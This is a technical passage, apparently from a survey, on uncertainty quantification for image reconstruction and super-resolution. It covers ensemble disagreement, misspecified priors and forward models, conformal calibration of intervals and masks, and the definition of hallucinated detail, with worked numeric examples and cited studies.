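Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points will not learn exactly the same prior. If θ stands for the network's learned settings, the law of total variance applies again:

Var(b | y) = E_θ[Var(b | y, θ)] + Var_θ(E[b | y, θ])

The first term is the average spread within each model, and the second is the disagreement between the models' averages. A single model's spread leaves out the second term. Papers often call that term epistemic uncertainty and the first aleatoric, although Zheng, Dewil and Arias (2026), in *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images*, note that there is no widespread agreement on precise definitions.

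In the Gaussian example, b rises by 1 for every unit of a. Suppose five models learned this slope as 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. For a reading of 1, their averages for b range from 0.72 to 0.88, and the differences between them add only 0.003 to the variance. For a reading of 10, about nine standard deviations from typical training readings, the averages range from 7.2 to 8.8 and the differences add 0.32. Yet each model's own variance is about 0.7 for both readings.

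*Active Diffusion-Based Inference for Ill-Posed Inverse Problems under Incomplete Priors* (2026) uses disagreement between separately trained diffusion models to decide where to run new simulations. When the truth lies outside the training region, a single model can return a low variance, but separately trained models tend to give different answers. The method runs simulations in the regions their answers indicate, then retrains the models. This works if you can simulate or collect more cases where the training data were thin.

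Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. All five models above assume that b rises in a straight line with a. If b levels off at 3, their answers for a reading of 10 are all more than twice the true value, and the spread among them is far smaller than the error. Networks with the same architecture and training images can likewise share errors that comparing their outputs doesn't reveal.

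### Why unanimous samples can all be wrong

A posterior is conditional on everything the program assumes. If the prior gives a structure zero probability, Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by zero, so the structure's posterior probability is zero whatever the measurement. Suppose every training block in the four-pixel example was bright on the left. Then for a reading of 10, every sample is bright on the left, and the spread is zero even when the true block is bright on the right.

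A structure that is rarer in the training data than in practice causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a lesion appears in one training scan in 1,000 but in one clinic patient in 20, and a particular measurement is ten times as probable with the lesion as without it. The correct probability of a lesion is about 34%, but a model that has learned the training frequencies gives about 1%, so a small set of its samples will usually not show the lesion.

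In *A Stability Benchmark of Generative Regularizers for Inverse Problems*, Denker, Hertrich and Neumayer (2026) measured how training on the wrong data affects accuracy. They reconstructed walnuts from simulated CT scans with 32 viewing angles, using DiffPIR and several other methods. They then divided each result's squared misfit to the data by the squared misfit that noise alone would cause.

| Training images | PSNR of DiffPIR | Misfit |
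|---|---|---|
| Walnuts | 30.90 dB | 0.80 |
| Faces of celebrities | 27.57 dB | 0.87 |
| Random ellipses | 24.70 dB | 0.41 |
| Scans of human organs | 21.44 dB | 0.35 |

When the training images were faces, accuracy fell by 3.3 dB but the misfit hardly changed, so a data-consistency check would not have detected the drop. The low misfits for ellipses and organs might have led someone to suspect that the program was reproducing noise. A learned penalty with about 10,000 parameters, compared with 80 million for the diffusion models, started at 29.07 dB and lost at most 2.6 dB under the same changes. Denker and colleagues suspect that large models are more sensitive because they reproduce their training images more strictly. In another test, they removed a region from a photograph of a cat, and a model trained on human faces filled it with a human face.

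Results that barely change from run to run can still be wrong. Denker and colleagues repeated scans with 16 angles, each time with fresh noise. Total variation made nearly the same errors every time, so its PSNR had a standard deviation of only 0.05 dB, compared with 0.31 dB for a learned penalty with 4 million parameters. Yet the learned penalty was more than 6 dB more accurate on the test set.

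Reducing the noise in a simulation can expose an error of this kind. With 128 angles, very little detail is missing, so a good method should approach the truth as the noise disappears. One method based on a flow model, a close relative of diffusion models, improved from 36.2 to 45.4 dB as the noise standard deviation fell from 0.005 to zero. DPS stayed at about 27 dB throughout, so most of its remaining error came from the method itself.

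### Wrong blur, wrong gain and new instruments

An error in the forward operator can change even the detail that the camera doesn't measure. If a new camera reads 10% higher than the old one, a block with a mean of 10 gives a reading of 11. A program still set up for the old camera will then produce samples that all have a mean of 11. The odds that the left side is the bright one also change, from 1:1 to 9:1, because 9:1 would be correct if the mean really were 11.

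Denker and colleagues tested two errors of this general kind in their CT simulations. They shifted each viewing angle at random by up to 0.7 degrees while the reconstruction program still used the original angles, and separately replaced constant noise with noise that grew with the signal. Each error lowered the score by roughly 1 to 2 dB. They scored only single reconstructions, so the results do not show how the errors affected the spread. But there is no reason to expect a sampler that treats the assumed angles as exact to produce more varied samples when those angles are wrong.

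If you know roughly how uncertain the instrument is, you can include that uncertainty in the likelihood. Let ψ stand for the uncertain settings, such as the blur, and q(ψ) for the probability of each value. The likelihood of an image is then an average over the possible settings:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, ψ) q(ψ) dψ

Shangguan and Goyal (2026), in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Uncertain Forward Models*, approximate this average with a Gaussian whose covariance is

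S(x) = Σ_e + J(x) Σ_ψ J(x)ᵀ

Here Σ_e is the noise covariance, Σ_ψ describes the uncertainty in the settings, and J(x) is how much the predicted measurement of image x changes when the settings change.

In the four-pixel sensor example, where the gain was known exactly, a reading of 10 favored a block mean of 10 over a mean of 12 by a factor of about 3,000. Now suppose the gain has a standard deviation of 5%. For a mean of 10, the variance of the reading rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + (10 × 0.05)² = 0.5, and for a mean of 12 it rises to 0.61. The factor falls to about 29, so a pattern that was nearly ruled out before might now appear in some of the samples.

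A wrong gain moves all readings up or down together, and a wrong blur changes edges in a recognisable pattern. The covariance S(x) lets the program discount mismatches that follow such a pattern without discounting others. Simply assuming noisier data would throw away this information. In a test on 16 photographs with motion blur, PnP-DM reached 17.87 dB when it treated the average blur as exact, 23.37 dB with the best uniform increase in noise variance, and 26.64 dB with the structured covariance.

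Across samplers, the method cut mean squared error by 9% to 20% for Gaussian blur. For motion blur, it cut the error by 51% to 92% in samplers that otherwise used the average blur. These reductions are so large partly because one average blur poorly describes blurs that differ in direction and length. In MRI with uncertain coil sensitivities, PSNR rose by only 0.01 dB. The CRPS fell in all 12 comparisons of sampler and task, but a lower CRPS does not establish that the new samples are calibrated.

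The method also needs a reasonable description of the instrument's uncertainty. For deblurring, the gains remained when the assumed mean or covariance was off by up to about 20%. Shangguan and Goyal did not test motion blurs from a different population than the one they had described to the program, as could happen with a new instrument.

### Outliers

A dead pixel or a stray reflection can produce a reading far outside the assumed noise. In the Gaussian example, a faulty reading of 10 moves the estimate of a to 8, but the reported variance is still 0.2, because the variance in a linear Gaussian model does not depend on the reading. You can catch this fault by checking the reading, since readings should have a standard deviation of only about 1.1. This check cannot detect a false assumption about b.

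Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Outlier-robust Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inverse Problems*, studied how far a bad measurement can move the posterior that DPS produces. For linear problems, they prove that

D_KL(p(x | y*) ‖ p(x | y)) ≤ C ‖y* − y‖²

where y* is the noise-free measurement, C is a constant and D_KL measures how much two distributions differ. Small measurement errors therefore have small effects, which is what "stable" means here. But the bound has no ceiling, so it offers no protection against a very large error in a few pixels.

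Their remedy gives each reading a weight that depends on its mismatch r with the current reconstruction:

w(r) = 1 / √(1 + r²/c²)

A reading whose mismatch is small compared with the threshold c gets nearly full weight, while one with a mismatch of 10c gets a weight of about 0.1. The program resets c at every step from the current mismatches. These weights put a fixed upper limit on how much the posterior can change.

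On 100 simulated scattering problems, outliers reduced the PSNR of DPS from 26.26 to 19.37 dB, and the weighted version reached 25.24 dB. With heavy-tailed noise, where extreme values blend into the ordinary ones, the gain was smaller, from 21.53 to 23.84 dB. On clean data, the weights lowered PSNR by only 0.25 dB. Yang and colleagues report image quality but not coverage, so it is unknown whether the intervals improved too. The weights are also a risk when looking for rare structures, because a real but unusual feature can fit the current reconstruction poorly, and the program might then discount the readings that recorded it.

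### Estimating uncertainty without high-resolution truth

The tests so far need cases where the truth is known, which satellite operators rarely have. But a satellite can take a burst of slightly shifted low-resolution images, and Zheng and colleagues use one image from each burst to check a prediction made from the others.

The network receives all the frames except one and predicts a high-resolution image û with a variance ν for each pixel. For a pixel z in the held-out frame, with known noise variance r, the training loss is

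(z − û)² / (2(ν + r)) + ½ log(ν + r)

The first part of the loss penalises a variance that is too small for the actual error, and the second penalises one that is too large. The average loss is lowest when ν + r equals the mean squared error of the prediction. If the mean squared error on the held-out pixels is 0.95 and the noise variance is 0.25, the network learns ν = 0.7. This works even if the posterior is not Gaussian.

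Each low-resolution frame contains one in four of the high-resolution pixels. During training, the program shifts the grid at random so that every pixel is sometimes a target. Zheng and colleagues prove that the best possible network then learns the true posterior mean and variance of each pixel. If the network's mean is wrong, the learned variance also includes the squared error of that mean, which makes it a better guide to the actual error.

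The proof depends on a known sampling pattern, shifts that reach every pixel and an accurate noise variance. If the operator believed the noise variance was 0.45 instead of 0.25, the network would learn ν = 0.5 instead of 0.7. The method would also fail if every frame recorded only the means of the same 2×2 blocks, because a network could then divide the brightness within each block in any way and still predict the held-out frame equally well. The pixels describe the scene after the optics have blurred it, so the variance does not include detail lost to the blur. For the SkySat satellites in the study, the blur limits the enlargement to about twofold.

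On simulated SkySat images, the network had a PSNR of 54.05 dB, compared with 54.24 dB for the same network trained with high-resolution truth. Its variances matched the actual squared errors equally well, but its 90% intervals were about 9% shorter. Its stated and measured coverage differed by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the pixel's position in the grid, compared with 2 to 3 points for the network trained with the truth. These coverage results suggest that the network trained without the truth slightly underestimated the variance. The intervals, unlike the variances, assume a Gaussian posterior.

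With only one image of each scene, you can use symmetry instead. A standard parametric bootstrap treats the reconstruction as the truth, simulates a new measurement of it, reconstructs from that measurement, and records the difference between the two reconstructions. This works poorly when the null space is large. If a program reconstructs a reading of 10 as the flat block (10, 10; 10, 10), the simulated reading is 10 again, the second reconstruction is identical, and the estimated error is zero.

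Tachella and Pereyra (2023), in *Equivariant Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Inverse Problems*, add a transformation, such as a shift or a rotation:

1. Transform the reconstruction.
2. Simulate its measurement, including noise.
3. Reconstruct from that measurement.
4. Undo the transformation and record the difference from the original reconstruction.
5. Repeat with other transformations and fresh noise.

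In a simple example, an instrument measures a row of four pixels, (0, 0, 20, 20), by averaging neighbouring pairs, and a program reconstructs the row by copying each average into both pixels of its pair. The reconstruction is perfect. Shifting the row one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around, gives (20, 0, 0, 20). The edges between 0 and 20 now fall inside the pairs, so the instrument cannot record them. Both averages are 10 and the reconstruction is (10, 10, 10, 10), so every pixel is off by 10.

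The method assumes that transformed scenes are as plausible as the originals. *Equivariant Splitting* (2025) states this as the condition that the image distribution does not change under the transformations. The assumption is reasonable for shifts of aerial photographs, but less so for large rotations of brain scans, where left, right, top and bottom have fixed meanings. The transformation also has to change what the instrument misses. Rotating a single 2×2 block leaves its mean the same, so the rotation adds no information.

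The bootstrap is also limited to showing how well the program recovers the kinds of detail already in its reconstruction. Symmetry alone cannot remove this limit. If the original reconstruction is the flat row (10, 10, 10, 10), every shift of it is also flat, and the estimated error is zero even if the truth was (20, 0, 0, 20). Tachella and Pereyra report that the bootstrap estimated uncertainty more accurately than competing methods on three imaging problems, but a reconstruction method that smooths away all fine detail would leave the bootstrap little to test.

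A follow-up, *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), adjusts the bootstrap's error estimates using measurements alone. The adjustment leaves out errors in the null space because low-resolution measurements contain no information about them.

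## Turning spread into intervals and masks with guarantees

A sampler's spread can leave out some of its errors, but comparing its output with the truth reveals them. Conformal calibration makes this comparison on held-out cases and adjusts the intervals until they contain the truth often enough, regardless of why they were too narrow. In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Image Super-Resolution*, Chakraborti and Dey (2025) call for calibrated bounds in medical imaging, and would ideally like a patient's image to stay the same from run to run. Fixing the random seed would make the runs identical without making the image more accurate, so calibration has to measure errors as well as differences between runs.

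### Calibrating with 99 scans

Suppose you want a 90% interval for the width of a blood vessel, and you have 99 scans with known widths that played no part in training. The standard procedure is split conformal prediction, which Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2025) review in *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems*:

1. Choose an error score that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the absolute error divided by the sampler's spread.
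2. Calculate the score for each of the n calibration scans.
3. Sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ and α is the allowed error rate.
4. For a new scan, report every width whose score would be no larger than that value.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the 90th smallest score is 3.3, the interval for a new scan is the predicted width plus or minus 3.3 times the spread. Correct Gaussian samples would have given a multiplier of about 1.64, so calibration has roughly doubled the length of the interval to make up for a spread about half as large as it should be.

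The guarantee requires the calibration scans and the new scan to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the 100 cases would not change their joint probability. If there are no ties, the new scan's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its interval contains the true width exactly when the rank is 90 or lower, which has probability 90/100. The argument does not depend on the sampler, the prior or the forward operator. For other values of n, the coverage is between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

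This 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as new scans. With 99 calibration scans, the long-run coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, and about 6% of sets give coverage below 85%. With 999 scans, the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration scans, a 95% interval 19 and a 99% interval 99. With only eight scans, k for a 90% interval would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the only valid interval is infinite.

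Another common score starts from an interval that the sampler already provides, such as the range from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile:

s = max(q_low − z, z − q_high)

The score is how far the true value z falls outside the interval, and it is negative when z is inside. If the 90th smallest score is 0.4 mm, calibration adds 0.4 mm to each end. If it is −0.1 mm, the intervals were too wide, and calibration trims 0.1 mm from each end.

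### What 90% means for an image

A vessel has one width, but an image has thousands of pixels, and "90% intervals" can then refer to three different guarantees.

| Guarantee | Exact statement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pixels | On average, at least 90% of pixels are inside their intervals | All the misses can fall on one structure or in a few images |
| Each pixel separately | At every position, the interval contains the truth in at least 90% of images | Almost every image can have misses somewhere |
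| Whole image at once | In at least 90% of images, every pixel is inside its interval | One image in ten can have any number of misses |

In a 256×256 image, the first two guarantees both allow about 6,554 misses on average. You can get the third by using the largest standardised error in each image as that image's score, but the intervals become much wider. If the errors were independent and Gaussian, each interval would have to extend 4.8 standard deviations either way instead of 1.64. Even then, separate intervals do not restrict combinations of pixel values, so in the four-pixel example they also allow the flat block.

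Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues introduced a widely used method for pixel intervals in 2022. *QUTCC* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it under the name Im2Im. A network first learns a lower and an upper quantile for each pixel. The training loss for quantile q multiplies the error by q when the prediction is too low and by 1 − q when it is too high. For q = 0.95, a prediction that is too low counts 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the prediction up to the 95% quantile.

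These learned quantiles can be wrong, so a single factor λ then stretches or shrinks every interval. Write R(λ) for the expected share of pixels outside their intervals. The method chooses the smallest λ that keeps an upper confidence bound on R below α, and it guarantees that

P(R(λ) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the choice of calibration images, so this guarantee limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set, while the plain conformal guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. The extra protection makes the intervals wider. With 1,000 calibration images, δ = 0.1 and the simplest such bound (Hoeffding's), the measured share of misses must be below 6.6% to guarantee that the true share is at most 10%.

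Using one factor for all pixels makes some intervals wider than necessary when some parts of an image need more correction than others. K-RCPS, which Teneggi and colleagues published in 2023, gives each group of pixels its own factor but uses the same grouping for every image. In QUTCC, the network takes the quantile q as an input, and calibration adjusts the two values of q that set the bounds instead of stretching the intervals. Changing q moves the bounds by different amounts in different places, so the correction can follow the content of the image. For the MRI task, the calibrated values were 0.038 and 0.957, close to the nominal 0.05 and 0.95. For images with Poisson noise, they were within a millionth of 0 and 1, so the network's quantile labels were badly wrong there.

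Ye and colleagues tested five tasks with a target miss rate of 10%. QUTCC had the shortest average intervals of the conformal methods on all five. On MRI, its intervals were only about 1% shorter than Im2Im's (0.1083 against 0.1096, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1). The largest gain was for Poisson noise, where the average length fell from 0.047 to 0.040. But Im2Im's intervals missed only 4.9% of pixels on that task, compared with 9.3% for QUTCC, so part of the gain came from using more of the allowed error. Ten separately trained networks, calibrated to the same target, gave shorter intervals than QUTCC on four of the five tasks but required roughly ten times as much training.

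Three of the tasks were pure denoising, so they had no null space. In MRI, the gain over Im2Im rose from 0.45% at fourfold acceleration to 2.8% at sixteenfold. This suggests that adaptive calibration helps somewhat more when more information is missing.

QUTCC's calibration counts misses over all pixels in all calibration images, so it guarantees coverage for an overall share of pixels, not 90% coverage at each position or over a whole image. Ye and colleagues note that conformal methods for images generally lack such joint guarantees.

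### A mask of trusted pixels

Few people can use an interval for every pixel. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformalized Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) describes a method that instead produces one sharp image and a mask that marks the pixels to trust. The method runs the generator several times and computes a score σ_p for how much the outputs vary around each pixel p. The mask marks the pixels with σ_p ≤ t, and calibration sets the threshold t.

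The method controls the worst error inside the trusted area. Let D_p(x, x̂) measure how much the true image x and the output x̂ differ around pixel p, on a scale from 0 to 3. For n calibration images with measurements y_i, the threshold is the largest t that satisfies

(1/(n + 1)) × [ Σ_i max_{p: σ_p(y_i) ≤ t} D_p(x_i, x̂_i) + 3 ] ≤ α

With 299 calibration images and α = 0.1, for example, the worst errors in the trusted areas may add up to at most 27.

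The added 3 stands for the new image's unknown error. If you knew it, you could choose t so that the average worst error over all n + 1 images was at most α. By exchangeability, the new image is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected worst error would also be at most α. Replacing the unknown error with the largest possible value can only lower t and shrink the mask, so the guarantee still holds.

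This is conformal risk control, which extends conformal calibration from hits and misses to any bounded loss that never decreases as t increases. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, the added term is 1. With 99 images and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine misses, which gives the same threshold as the 90th smallest score.

An average of 0.1 is weaker than it may sound, because it allows one image in 30 to contain an error of 3 if all the others are perfect. The meaning depends on D_p, for which Adame and colleagues suggest three options:

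- the colour difference at the pixel itself
- the colour difference after blurring both images, so that one wrong pixel among many correct ones matters less
- a mark of 1 where a person comparing the two images would see a difference, and 0 elsewhere

The third option gives the clearest guarantee. With α = 0.1, the trusted area of a new image has at most a 10% chance of containing any visible difference. People need to mark differences only in the calibration images.

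Blurring enlarges the trusted area, but it can hide the errors that matter most in super-resolution. The bright-left and bright-right blocks have the same mean, so if the blur averages over the whole block, D_p is zero even when the output shows the wrong one. The more D_p resembles the original low-resolution measurement, the less it tests the detail the generator added.

Adame and colleagues calibrated the mask on 1,600 high-resolution photographs from the Liu4K collection and tested it on another 400.

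| Target α | Trusted share with a colour error | Average worst colour error in that area | Trusted share with human-marked differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 57% | 0.07 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 77% | 0.09 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 0.14 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.14 | 50% |

The colour-based mask met its targets closely. At α = 0.1, the PSNR inside the trusted area was 28.6 dB, compared with 26.8 dB for the whole image. At α = 0.2, the mask excluded nothing, because the average worst error over the whole image was only 0.14. Anyone who chose that target without checking the calibration errors would get an uninformative mask. With human-marked differences, a target of 0.1 left only about a quarter of the image trusted.

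The guarantee holds for any σ_p, but a poor σ_p makes the mask less useful. If every run of the generator makes the same mistake at a pixel, the variance there is zero, and no threshold above zero can exclude that pixel. If such mistakes are common in the calibration images, an empty mask may be the only one that meets the target, while rare ones stay in the trusted area as part of the average error the target allows.

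Large generators create another difficulty, because their training data may include some of the calibration images. The generator may reproduce those images unusually well, which makes the threshold too lenient. Adame and colleagues prove that the expected error is then at most

α × (n_new + n_leaked + 1) / (n_new + 1)

In the worst case, the leaked images contribute no error, and only the new ones limit the threshold. With 400 calibration images, of which 100 leaked, the bound grows by a factor of 401/301, or about 1.33, so a target of 0.1 becomes 0.133. You could compensate by calibrating at 0.075, but you would need an upper limit on the number of leaked images, which is hard to find for a model trained on pictures from across the internet.

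### Several quantities under one guarantee

A radiologist might want intervals for five findings from one scan. If each interval has 90% coverage, the chance that all five are right could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. If the errors are independent, that chance is 59%, and raising each interval's coverage to 97.9% brings it to 90%. But errors from the same blurred scan tend to occur together, which makes these wider intervals wider than necessary.

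Wen and colleagues calibrate all the intervals together. Errors in millimetres can't be compared directly with errors in probability, so the method first converts each error to a rank, using a separate set of tuning cases. A width error larger than 95% of those in the tuning set has a rank of 0.95. A scan's score is the highest rank among its targets, and split conformal calibration finds a threshold λ that the score stays at or below in at least 90% of cases. Each target's interval contains every value whose rank would be at most λ. If the highest rank is at most λ, the others are too, so in those cases every interval contains its true value.

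Many sets of intervals could reach the required joint coverage. With unlimited data, this method finds one that makes the highest single-target coverage as low as possible, hence the name "minimax". This is meant to avoid giving any one target a needlessly wide interval.

The tests used knee MRI scans at eightfold acceleration, with 32 posterior samples per image. Wen and colleagues set aside 656 images for tuning and repeatedly split the rest into 1,073 for calibration and 459 for testing. In one experiment, the intervals were for a classifier's outputs for five knee abnormalities. With a joint coverage target of 90%, the minimax method covered all five in 90.0% of test cases, compared with 93.4% for the correction that assumes independence. In another, the intervals were for four measures of how closely the reconstruction matched the true image. Joint coverage was 90.0% for the minimax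 method and 92.6% for the correction, and the minimax intervals were shorter for all four measures. An alternative that rescaled each error by the sampler's spread also met the joint target, but its intervals contained the truth almost always for PSNR and much less often for LPIPS.

The intervals for the five abnormalities cover the output the classifier would have given for the fully sampled image. They do not account for the classifier's mistakes, so a 90% interval from 0.7 to 0.8 does not mean that the patient has a 70% to 80% chance of a torn meniscus.

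Joint calibration also lets you stop a scan early and keep the intended coverage. Suppose the scanner collects data in five rounds and stops when an interval is short enough. If you calibrate each round separately, every round has 90% coverage on its own, but the scan tends to stop at intervals that happen to be too short. When Wen and colleagues stopped scans using a bound on image quality, coverage fell below the target with separate calibration. Calibrating the five rounds jointly restored it, but scans took somewhat longer on average.

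The method is sensitive to the number of tuning cases. An error larger than every error in the tuning set has a rank of 1. If the threshold λ is also 1, no rank can exceed it, and the interval becomes infinite. In a test with simulated numbers, the minimax method needed about 5,000 tuning cases to match the rescaling method. Wen and colleagues suspect that too few tuning cases caused an unusually wide interval in the MRI experiment at 95%.

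### Bands from an assumption about the signal

Conformal guarantees average over images, but Horváth and Csáji (2025), in *Single Image Inpainting and Super-Resolution with Simultaneous Uncertainty Guarantees by Universal Reproducing Kernels*, aim to cover every missing pixel of an image at once. They treat the image as a continuous function f and assume that the recorded pixels give its exact values at certain points. They also assume that f belongs to a known reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is a set of functions with a norm ‖f‖ that limits how large or irregular they can be. They need an upper bound κ on ‖f‖² that holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

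To test a candidate value for a missing pixel, the method adds it to the recorded pixels and finds the function of smallest norm that passes through all of them. If even that function has a squared norm above κ, the method rejects the candidate. The values that remain at position u form the interval

f̄(u) ± √( g(u) × (κ − ‖f̄‖²) )

Here f̄ is the smallest-norm function through the recorded pixels alone. The factor g(u) is zero at a recorded pixel and larger where the recorded pixels constrain the value at u less. Suppose one pixel has a recorded value of 0.5, and the kernel is 1 for a pixel with itself and 0.8 between neighbours. Then f̄ is 0.4 at the neighbour, ‖f̄‖² is 0.25 and g is 0.36. With κ = 0.5 the interval is 0.4 ± 0.30, and with κ = 1 it is 0.4 ± 0.52, so the width depends strongly on the assumed bound.

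If the true image f satisfies ‖f‖² ≤ κ, then f passes through the recorded pixels and through the true value at every other position. The method therefore never rejects a true value, and all the intervals are correct simultaneously. The 90% probability applies to this one condition, not to each pixel separately.

The difficulty is finding κ. One option is to calculate the norms of 1,000 similar images and use a value that at least 950 of them do not exceed. Like conformal calibration, this requires the other images to be representative of the new one. The other is to estimate κ from the recorded pixels alone, assuming that the image contains no frequencies above a known limit and that the pixels are at uniformly random positions. But in super-resolution the pixels are on a regular grid. Real cameras also record noisy averages, not exact values at points, although Horváth and Csáji say that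 the method can be extended to noisy data.

The experiments used photographs shrunk by keeping one pixel in 16, which fits the assumption of exact values. On 12 photographs, the reconstruction f̄ had an average PSNR of 21.6 dB, compared with 20.5 dB for bilinear interpolation and 16.7 dB for EDSR, a neural network. EDSR was probably unsuited to inputs made this way, since it did worse than simple interpolation. The experiments measured accuracy but not the coverage or width of the bands, so they do not show whether the bands are correct or useful on real photographs.

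### When an average of 90% hides 60%

Suppose 80% of images are easy, with Gaussian errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 20% are hard, with a standard deviation of 2.66. If you give every image an interval of the same width, calibration sets it at ±2.24. Coverage is 97.5% for the easy images and 60% for the hard ones:

0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%

The guarantee is correct but misleading for anyone with a hard image. A more extreme program could also achieve 90% coverage by reporting every possible value for a random 90% of images and an empty interval for the rest.

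A better score, the error divided by the sampler's spread, can fix the first problem if the spread correctly reflects the difference in difficulty. The intervals become ±1.64 for easy images and ±4.38 for hard ones. Both groups have 90% coverage, and the average half-width falls slightly, from 2.24 to 2.19. But if the spread is the same for both groups, dividing by it changes nothing. Calibration corrects only the overall size of the spread, so the sampler must still produce a larger spread for hard images.

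When the spread can't do this, you can calibrate each group separately. With 500 calibration images, the 100 hard ones would set the interval for new hard images, and each group would have its own 90% guarantee. This requires knowing each new image's group in advance, such as which scanner took it. If the group depends on the true answer, such as whether the patient has a lesion, you can instead compare each candidate answer with the calibration cases in its own group. You would keep a lesion size of 5 mm if its score was normal for patients with lesions, and a size of zero if its score was normal for patients without them. This gives 90% coverage among patients with lesions, but more reports will include both a lesion and no lesion as possible answers.

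Groups can't be made arbitrarily small. With 20 calibration cases of a rare disease, the rule uses the 19th smallest score. Coverage then averages 90.5%, but it varies between sets of 20 cases with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual measurement without assumptions about the data. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman proved in 2014 that such intervals would have to be infinitely wide on average when measurements vary continuously. The exact same measurement almost never occurs twice, so you can't estimate its error from past cases unless you assume that similar measurements have similar errors.

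### Changed data and intervals that are too wide

A new scanner or a different group of patients breaks exchangeability. If errors become 50% larger after calibration, a 90% interval for a Gaussian error covers the truth only 73% of the time, and the program's output does not show the drop in coverage.

The knee images in the minimax experiments are slices, so a random split can put slices from the same knee in both the calibration and test sets. The measured coverage therefore applies to new slices from a similar mix of knees. A guarantee about new patients would require treating each patient as one calibration case, which leaves far fewer cases.

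Weighting the calibration cases can correct for some changes in the data. Wen and colleagues point to several methods for data that are not exchangeable, including one that Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. It weights each calibration case by how common its measurement is now, divided by how common it was during calibration. If 80% of the calibration images were easy and 20% hard, but a new clinic sees equal numbers of each, coverage with the fixed ±2.24 interval would fall to about 79%. Giving easy cases a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard cases 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 restores average coverage to 90%. The unequal weights make the estimate less precise, so 500 calibration images give only about as much precision as 320 equally weighted ones.

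But these weights can correct only for a change in how often different measurements occur. If a disease becomes more common, the same measurement may also become more likely to come from a patient with a lesion. In that case, you need new calibration cases with known truth from the new setting.

A valid interval can also be too wide to be useful. Wen and colleagues stress that their guarantee holds no matter how poor the sampler is, because a worse sampler leads to wider intervals. Any report should therefore give the average width alongside the coverage. A better sampler or score can shorten intervals that are wide because the sampler is poor. But in the four-pixel example with even odds, the top-left pixel's interval has to run from 0 to 20 however many calibration cases you have, and only a different measurement, such as the shifted exposure, can shorten it.

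## Bounding and detecting invented detail

A calibrated interval limits errors on average over many scans, but a radiologist may need to know whether one bright spot on one scan is real. Before running any reconstruction program, you can estimate how large a false detail could be if you know the forward operator. You can also check the reconstructed image afterward, although most such checks need the true image.

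### What counts as a hallucination

How much false but realistic detail matters depends on what the image is for, and researchers define hallucination accordingly.

In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) count both false structures that a program adds and true ones that it removes. In one of their CT examples, a network enlarged a scan fourfold and showed two loops of bowel where the patient had one. The result looked normal, and only a close comparison with the original scan exposed the error.

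*Hallucination Score* (2025), which deals with enlarged photographs, uses a more lenient definition. Detail that fits the low-resolution input but differs from the original counts as a hallucination only to the extent that a person would notice something wrong with it. Invented bark on a tree is acceptable if it looks natural, and a blurry picture may contain no hallucinations. But a similarly blurry scan of a liver could hide a tumour, and hiding it would count as a hallucination under Kc and colleagues' definition.

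Even experts who share a definition of hallucination may disagree about which parts of an image meet it. In *HalluGen*, Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues (2025) asked two such experts to mark the hallucinated areas in 50 images. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.30, where 0 is expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

The definition also affects how to read clinical results. Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared standard brain MRI with faster scans processed by Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction program. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) quote the main figures in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases and matched or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences. Yet new artifacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem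 and cerebellum were also less clearly delineated. In two patients, new artifacts in the temporal lobes could have been mistaken for lesions, but other sequences from the same examinations showed no lesions there.

Iagaru and colleagues cite this study as evidence that hallucinations are not rare, but the 84.8% covers artifacts of every kind. A radiologist might recognise many of them as artifacts, so the share of sequences with a convincing false lesion could be much lower. By contrast, raters in *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* had no significant preference between deep-learning and conventional scans with respect to artifacts, and the study found no clear case of hidden disease. A rater can easily prefer an image that contains a natural-looking false detail, so neither kind of quality rating shows whether a particular structure is real.

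### What the measurement can and cannot test

Kim and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the measurement and extrinsic if it is consistent with it. Suppose the true four-pixel block is bright on the right and the reading, which is the mean of the four pixels, is 10. An output of (24, 0; 24, 0) is an intrinsic hallucination because its mean is 12. An output of (20, 0; 20, 0) is an extrinsic one because it is bright on the wrong side but passes the consistency check with a mean of 10.

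A program can largely avoid contradicting the data by forcing its output to match them. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues point out in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) that for such programs, the errors that matter are in the null space.

### How far apart the possible answers are

The feasible set F_y for a measurement y has a diameter:

diam(F_y) = max ‖x − x′‖ for x and x′ in F_y

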